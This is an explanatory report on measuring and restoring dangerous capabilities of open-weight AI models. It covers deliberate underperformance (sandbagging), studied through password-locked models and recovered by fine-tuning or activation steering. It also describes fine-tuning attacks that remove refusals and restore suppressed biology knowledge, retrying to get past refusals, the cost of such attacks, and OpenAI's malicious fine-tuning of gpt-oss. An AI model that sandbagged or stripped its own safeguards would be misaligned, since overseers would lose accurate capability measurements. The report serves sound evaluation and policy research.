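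Wrong instructions can also be dangerous. In an audit, 6.9% of the protected models' outputs were judged to potentially increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of unprotected models' ordinary errors. People who download a modified copy without knowing about the defence may believe its answers. Russinovich regards disclosure as a requirement for using the method and does not claim to have shown that the false answers are consistently safe.

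### Filtering the training data

All of these defences leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to stop the model from learning it, as Birch's developer did. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A looser version used a second program in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

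The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

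O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the effect of filtering lasted by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning the material, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

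Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that it is not much in absolute terms. The attack used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs and cost $136, assuming a rental price of $4 per GPU-hour. They add that anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more.

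A later paper disputes what the resistance measures. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats training as a channel that carries information from the data into the weights. If 𝒟<sub>H</sub> is a sample of harmful documents and Θ the finished weights, perfect filtering gives

$$I(\mathcal{D}_H;\Theta) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other. The weights then contain nothing specific to the excluded documents. But the model may have learned related science from harmless text, and the equation says nothing about how fast it would learn the rest. In a test on the *Deep Ignorance* models, rewriting the weights of the unfiltered model in a mathematically equivalent form made it slower to regain dangerous knowledge than the filtered one. Its outputs had not changed, and it had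 received no further training. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered models can therefore depend partly on how someone happens to write down the weights. This doesn't prove that filtering is useless, but it does mean that a slow recovery in one test is weak evidence of a high cost to threshold.

Researchers are also trying to improve on filtering. Rathi and Radford, cited in *DETER* (2026), filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents and found that this became more effective as models grew. *DETER* describes a way to use the excluded material during pretraining to make the model harder to fine-tune on the material's subject later.

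Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A user could supply such a passage in the prompt, or a search tool could find it. Models with circuit breaking resisted this, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the passage could read it without the model, so the model may add little to the baseline. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining dozens of papers that a novice would struggle to understand.

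Filtering probably works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Finding flaws in software seems closer to a general skill, since it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and a developer could hardly filter that knowledge out of the training data for a model meant to write code. Their evidence also comes from small models that perform much worse than others of their size, so the results may not hold for more capable ones.

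For a model that really lacks the knowledge, the main expense may be data. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and estimate that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Truly dangerous material might be harder to obtain than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. But once someone has paid for a dataset and shared it, others can use it without paying. An attacker may also be able to use other models. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that the outputs of a safeguarded model can help train a weaker open one, recovering about 40% of the gap in capability. A limit on the reference actor's data would have to specify whether that actor may use other models.

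## How far capability rises with scaffolding and better elicitation

A model that no longer refuses can still score badly because the tester prompted it poorly, gave it no tools or stopped it too soon. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in one evaluation and its score when testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities. Users can often close much of this gap without changing the weights, by paying for more running time or downloading better software. Any estimate of how easily someone could make a model dangerous has to include this gap.

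Any score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure might be due to the model or the setup, and testers can't try every setup to find out which. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

Even a nearly perfect test score can underestimate a model's capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of hacking exercises, the longest of which takes a skilled person 12 hours. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest exercises, so AISI could not tell from them how much harder the tasks could get before the models failed.

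### Sources of extra performance

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main ways to make a finished model more capable. The simplest is to change the prompt, for example by including a few solved problems or asking the model to work step by step. Tools can supply something the model lacks. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. It did not improve significantly at translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

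Repeated attempts help if someone can recognise a good answer. In one experiment in the review, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a copy fine-tuned to judge solutions chose the one to submit. Hackers may not need a judge, because they can run attack code and see whether it works. A model can also spend longer on a single attempt, checking and correcting its work. Some scaffolds divide the work among copies of a model, with some proposing the next step and others rating the proposals.

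Fine-tuning a model for a particular task changes its weights, but it can require little data and computation. OpenAI used about 6,200 human demonstrations to teach GPT-3 to research questions with a web browser. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took roughly 0.01% of the computation used for the original training.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since ten extra points in mathematics may be a bigger improvement than ten extra points in general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced it. They start with a model trained with an amount of computation *C* and record its score without the enhancement. Next they record its higher score with the enhancement. They then estimate *C*′, the amount of computation needed to train an unenhanced model of the same family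 to that higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is

$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, Google trained several sizes of its PaLM model on the same 780 billion tokens, so the training computation was proportional to the number of parameters. On a set of mathematical word problems, asking the 62-billion-parameter version to reason step by step raised its score by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The prompt was therefore equivalent to using roughly 9 times (540/62) as much training computation. It required no training, but answering took up to ten times as much computation.

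Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Gains ranged from 1 (no improvement) on some tests to more than 3,900 for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Combining enhancements could increase the gain. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned technical text had a gain of more than 67 in mathematics, and more than 2,000 when the model also wrote many solutions and submitted the most common answer.

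Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The review puts the cost of the computation for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, of which 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people can afford those amounts than can afford to train a leading model.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were rough to begin with. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their estimates are lower bounds because they had few model sizes to compare. They found that step-by-step prompting helped more recent models less. Developers have since trained their leading models to reason this way by default, so prompting them to do so presumably adds much less. The ratio is also meaningless for tasks that a bare model cannot do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, and these may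 include some of the most worrying tasks.

### Token budgets and scaffolds in 2026

Recent studies have mostly varied how long a model may work, measured by the number of tokens it reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

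Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attacker's model wrote working attack code one time in fifty, at $10 per attempt, each success would cost about $500. This assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that nobody notices the failures.

AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is presumably an extrapolation, since the longest task was 12 hours. AISI also found that progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because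 newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

The effect is much weaker on some other kinds of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets and up to 999 chances to submit an answer to each task. The gains below are averages in percentage points. The last two columns overlap, so they should not be added together.

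| Test | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
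| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports that performance on software engineering tasks rises by about 25% when the budget increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A tester could therefore conclude that extra computation is very helpful or nearly useless for programming, depending on the starting budget.

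McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, which makes repeated submissions look more helpful than they would be to many users. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 without it. Someone attacking a computer gets this kind of feedback in seconds, while someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days and use up materials, so the large gains in hacking probably don't carry over to biology.

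METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found in February that better-known scaffolds did not help much either. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for programming with their own models. METR repeatedly resampled the results to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop of acting and observing in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat a METR scaffold that uses teams of advisers and raters in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

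METR compared competent scaffolds with each other, so its results don't imply that a model does as well without one. They suggest that a regulator need not demand the most elaborate scaffold available, at least for these models and tasks. One possible reason is that the companies designed their products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

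In a review of ways to report ability, METR (2026) described a measure very similar to cost to threshold. If *s*(*x*) is the score a model reaches when someone spends *x* on running it, the spending needed for a fixed score *T* is

$$x_T = \inf\{x : s(x) \ge T\}$$

This is the least spending that reaches *T*, and it is infinite if the model cannot reach *T* at any price. It covers the cost of running a model, whereas the earlier definition of cost to threshold covers the cost of modifying it. A regulator would need to add the two, because an attacker could spend $2,000 once on fine-tuning and then $10 on every attempt. METR recommends counting every cost of an attempt, including any experiments the model has to run.

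### Experiments with a known hidden ability

Testers usually can't tell how much ability they have missed. Researchers have got around this by hiding an ability in a model themselves and then checking how much of it different methods recover. If the model scores *s*<sub>hidden</sub> with the ability hidden, *s*<sub>full</sub> with it available and *s*<sub>found</sub> after elicitation, the share recovered is

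$$r = \frac{s_{\text{found}} - s_{\text{hidden}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do their best only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains so little information. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some locked with a different password.

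Fine-tuning on demonstrations did not fully recover a model's hidden abilities when the demonstrations were often wrong or the model could not imitate them well. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers, still often worked when testers could recognise good answers but not write them. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may become unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. This would seriously limit tests of weapons expertise, because few people could write the demonstrations and fewer would be allowed to share them.

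A password lock is an artificial version of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a developer that hides abilities from an auditor to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions. They also consider that a future model might underperform without anyone training it to. In either case, the measured score would be too low, and a larger token budget might not raise it.

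In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for recovering hidden abilities in models. They found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the abilities, but activation steering failed. Activation steering alters the temporary values a model computes while processing an input, without changing its weights. They recommended fine-tuning, which was the only method that worked for programming tasks.

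In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, showed that the failure was partly due to how the steering was done. Earlier researchers had nudged the activations by adding a fixed amount. Le and colleagues instead set them, along one direction, to the value they have when the model is answering honestly. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. (A share above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.)

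The lock worked like a switch. In one small model, the value that controlled it was about −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero recovered only about a third of the ability on average, so a tester who stopped at zero might have concluded that the model had little hidden ability left.

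The new method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which may be hard to get from a model that underperforms for unknown reasons. Le and colleagues could not reliably apply what they learned from one way of hiding an ability to another. On programming tasks, the method recovered 92% or more in three models specialised for code, but only 39% in a general one.

Fine-tuning also failed against a password lock reinforced with circuit breaking, recovering no more than 19% of the ability even though the password restored almost all of it. Another circuit-broken model, released by Hofstätter and colleagues, seemed to recover 89% when Le and colleagues scored only its choice of answer. But much of its free writing was incoherent, and it recovered only 35% on a measure that required coherent text.

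### More cautious estimates from altered models

Che and colleagues argue that testers should alter a model's weights or activations even if users will only be able to send it prompts. They compare this to designing a building for several times the load it should ever carry. Since jailbreaks and fine-tuning draw on the same knowledge in the model, testers can use the model's score after fine-tuning as a warning about prompts they cannot foresee.

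One study attacked 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to suppress dangerous biological knowledge, using five prompting methods and six methods that alter the model. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and none of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 steps. For example, a version trained with circuit breaking scored 26% on WMDP-Bio, close to guessing. The best prompting attack raised its score only to 28%, but the best model-altering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

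That success against circuit breaking contrasts with the 19% that Le and colleagues recovered by fine-tuning. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and training differed, but they show that it is risky to treat one failed attempt at fine-tuning as proof that an ability is gone.

Le and colleagues call the scores of altered models "upper-bound estimates", which is too strong. When AISI tried an attack that most of Che's team had not seen, fine-tuning did at least as well on only 60 of the 65 versions. On the original Llama model, which had not undergone the suppression training, the best prompting attack reached 75% and the best alteration reached 71%. All the models came from one family, and a different method of fine-tuning might have found more. The attacks also don't measure what a model could do with tools or a longer budget. An altered model's score is therefore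 a lower bound on its capability, though usually a higher one than prompting attacks give.

Fine-tuning can also overstate a model's existing capability by teaching it something new. Unless the training data reveals the test answers, this is less of a problem for a standard based on ease of modification, because an attacker could teach the model the same thing.

### What published studies leave out

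A regulator relying on published research often could not tell how hard the researchers had tried to get the best performance from a model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Among papers that tested such models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed the setting. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test, which matters because companies update models without renaming them.

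Researchers also often tested a cheaper or weaker tier of model without making this clear in their conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 4,014 papers whose main model had a stronger sibling that was released within 90 days of it and was already available at the time of the test. They estimate that just over half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. In 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, although in most of these cases the researchers wrote only "ChatGPT" and the auditors had to infer the version.

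The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, on an index where a major new generation adds about 12 points. This figure is less reliable than the disclosure rates because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. The median gap was only 3.52 points for the 746 papers that stated a date and had a score on the index. Gringras and Salahshoor also used an AI model to read the papers, and humans checked a sample. Few of these papers were about dangerous abilities, but a health or education official who read them would tend to underestimate current systems.

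### Budgets and margins in a legal threshold

If a legal threshold specifies a score but no evaluation budget, a developer could stay below it by testing less. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, that model could fall on either side of it, depending on the token budget. The rule would need to specify the number of tokens and attempts, the tools, and whether the model is told when an answer is wrong.

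AISI recommends reporting the full curve of how scores change with computation and checking whether it has levelled off. A standard with a modification budget can require less, since the regulator needs the curve only up to what the reference actor could spend. McFadyen and colleagues note that the low end of the curve helps show what people with few resources could do, and the high end what well-funded groups could do. But if the curve is still rising steeply at that spending limit, a modest fall in prices could push the model over the threshold.

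The unit of the budget matters for the same reason. A limit of 50 million tokens stays the same, whereas $500 buys more computation as prices fall. A rule in dollars would therefore become stricter without any amendment, much as the British test for imitation guns does when household tools improve. A dollar limit would be closer to what an attacker can do, but developers would have to keep recalculating how much computation it buys.

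Thresholds based on training computation, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Executive Order 14110, don't count the computation used to run a model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much when it runs to perform equally well. By that estimate, a model trained on 10<sup>25</sup> operations could match one at the threshold by using about 25 times as much computation per task. MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, does not think this makes such thresholds useless, because the returns diminish and models with more training still do better with the same amount of computation per task.

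No budget for today's methods can cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which would trigger protective measures at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. If *L̂<sub>B</sub>*(*M*) is the best score testers have found within budget *B*, and *δ* is the buffer, the rule would cover a model when

$$\hat{L}_B(M) + \delta \ge T$$

With a threshold of 60 and a buffer of 10, a model whose best score was 52 would be covered. Choosing *δ* is the difficult part. Evaluators could keep an old model unchanged and retest it every year with the latest methods at the same budget, since any rise in its score would come from better elicitation. The past rate of improvement would be an imperfect guide, as the wide range of compute-equivalent gains suggests, but better than assuming that improvement has stopped.

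The buffer should also depend on how long the result must stay valid. A developer can retest a hosted model every few months and restrict it if a new method raises its score. For published weights, the buffer has to cover every method anyone invents while copies are in use.

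## Testing a deliberately modified model: laboratory practice and legal requirements

Published weights cannot be recalled, so a cautious developer modifies the model before release, as a determined misuser would, and then measures what it can do. OpenAI has published the most complete account of such a test.

### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates describe only the released version. They used what they called malicious fine-tuning to make a near-final copy of the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger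 OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the relevant threshold and further training seemed unlikely to change that.

Malicious fine-tuning simulates two things an attacker might do. The first is to remove the model's refusals, and the researchers cut the refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering the model's general ability. The second is to teach the model more about a dangerous field and train it to use suitable tools, such as a web browser for biology and a terminal for hacking. A company training the model for ordinary science could produce much the same result as the second step without any bad intent.

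The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker has far more resources than those assumed in most studies of refusal removal. The test also used OpenAI's own training methods, which few real attackers would have.

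But the large budget seems to have added little. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals, and an attacker with much less money could probably manage both. They did not measure how the scores varied with spending, so the study estimates latent capability at one large budget but not the cost to threshold.

The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High if it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 could. No test measures this directly, so Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 that didn't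 refuse. They also compared the modified model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | About 20% | Lower | About equal to all three |
| Tacit Knowledge (practical know-how, multiple choice) | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
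| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory procedures) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench (diagnosing failed experiments) | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Lower | Clearly above all three |

On the first test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the modified model beat the experts. On ProtocolQA, the modified model stayed below the expert baseline even though the researchers had built training data to improve that skill. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On these, the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek with browsing.

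OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in the model's pretraining data by about half. This appears to have had little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the cut. The strict filtering in *Deep Ignorance* had a much clearer effect, so removing only half of the material on a subject may achieve little. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might gain little by restoring the missing data, but they did not test this, and they list the omission among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

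In cybersecurity, fine-tuning barely helped. The researchers trained the model on 264 exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. Its score on harder, professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless it had hints. Other ways of improving performance added no more than four percentage points.

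The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking exercise, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach. Better scaffolding can help with these problems, and Wallace and colleagues admit that theirs was simple. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on the professional exercises. An attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws could make that many attempts, but the same number on a live network would probably attract attention.

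### The release decision and the objections to it

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders, reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. It found that on most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings were only part of the reason for the decision to publish the weights.

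METR (2025), an outside reviewer, assessed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement while the work was still under way. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI still improved the study in response by correcting an early version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, adding training data closer to that test, and stating its assumptions about the attacker.

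METR's main unresolved complaint is about the threshold for a High rating. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so its rating as below High appeared to depend heavily on that one test. METR asked which expert baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it did not share. Outsiders can therefore compare the modified model with o3, but they cannot tell how far either is from High.

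The choice of reference actor is also open to dispute. METR points out that OpenAI's threat model excluded anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. If a biotechnology start-up retrained gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then published the new weights, the result could be more dangerous than any model in the study. Since an attacker could download that version, the threat model should arguably use the start-up's budget instead of the attacker's. OpenAI would have needed a much larger experiment to cover this case, and it is hard to say how much retraining would be enough.

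The biology tests are also written substitutes for laboratory work. OpenAI partly addressed this by creating TroubleshootingBench from procedures that experts had used themselves and that do not appear online, so a model could not have memorised them. This improves the written test but does not show whether a novice with the model could carry out the procedure.

The researchers also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they compared a modified gpt-oss with largely unmodified competitors. They acknowledge that this underestimates the competitors. This error is the safer one to make when deciding whether to release gpt-oss, because it makes the model look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it was.

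A more lasting problem is that a comparison with competitors shifts as they improve. OpenAI used two kinds of baseline. Its definition of High in biology is fixed to the tools of 2021, while its comparison with other open models becomes easier to pass with every new release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level without any single one making a large difference. The comparison with o3 is useful only because OpenAI had placed o3 below a threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High, so falling short of the best hosted model would now be very weak evidence that an open model is safe.

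### Tests of later open-weight models

Government institutes have since tested several open-weight models from China, but mostly without modifying them. In July 2026, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a few days before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on a test of writing attack code, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for those models, though it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

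The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. They reported no need to do this with Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Wallace and colleagues not only removed obstacles but also trained their model further to make it more capable. The two institutes describe no attempt to make Kimi K3 better at hacking through further training, so its scores are closer to its observed capability than to its latent capability.

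AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI thinks this result slightly underestimates the two models because it made no special effort to elicit their abilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by trying again.

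The underestimate may be larger for an attacker with a fixed budget. AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens and attempts, which is a sensible way to compare them, but their prices differ widely. By AISI's figures, a full run on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

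Refusals can also leave a tester with no result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. An outside tester with ordinary access may therefore be unable to measure the latent capability of a well-protected hosted model, however dangerous the model would be if someone stole its weights.

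Researchers have also run fine-tuning tests on specialised biology models, which work with data such as genetic sequences. Developers sometimes leave hazardous data out of these models' training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may still be able to recover the missing abilities through fine-tuning, so developers cannot assume this protection will hold.

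Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM, has endorsed testing modified models in principle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open release. The framework also recommends retesting whenever the training data, tools or form of release changes materially. For GLM-5.3, it reports that selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings first, and that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

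Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single computing node, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. Because a skilled group can publish a modified copy for the others to use, the framework rates an open model by what the best-resourced group could get it to do.

If the budget were the only criterion, one that large would make almost any large model count as dangerous. Tse and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold through an overall judgment, which includes how well the society receiving the model could withstand misuse. When weights are published, people everywhere can download them, so that part of the judgment would presumably have to be based on the least prepared society.

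### What developers' own policies require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment. For each threat model, testers should approximate what the relevant adversary could get out of the model, and should fine-tune it if the company plans to release the weights. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI must either overcome the underperformance or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. The framework therefore covers latent capability, but OpenAI chooses the adversary and, as METR found, does not publish the decisive score.

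Other developers have made similar promises. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft asked testers to use fine-tuning and scaffolding, and to extrapolate from their own resources to those of the relevant attackers. Google DeepMind's framework of the same month called for scaffolding and other additions, so that tests would also cover the systems people were likely to build from a model. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic told testers to test versions without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on regular Risk Reports and provides for outside reviewers.

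None of these promises sets a budget, so "relevant attackers" could mean a student with a rented GPU or a foreign intelligence service.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. Its lowest score would have been 39%, for analysing and evaluating risk, so copying competitors would not solve the problem of testing.

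Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, mostly because the policies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The grades measure written commitments, and a company may test more carefully than its policy requires. OpenAI's published experiment with gpt-oss, for example, was much more specific than the definition of High it was meant to inform. But a regulator cannot hold a company to a practice it never promised to continue.

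Companies also revise these policies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in earlier revisions without clearly explaining why.

### What laws and official guidance require

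The European Union goes furthest in requiring developers to test what a modified model can do. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the misusers relevant to each risk could, and mentions fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and additional computing power as methods. Testing under the Code therefore covers latent capabilities. The Code doesn't specify how much money, time or skill to assume a misuser has, so much depends on the risk scenarios that each developer writes.

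In the United States, the closest equivalent is voluntary guidance on misuse risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, which developers can ignore without penalty. Under the second draft, published in January 2025, developers should describe the likely attackers and their resources and consider what those attackers could do to a model. The guidance also covers latent capability, with a budget that varies by threat.

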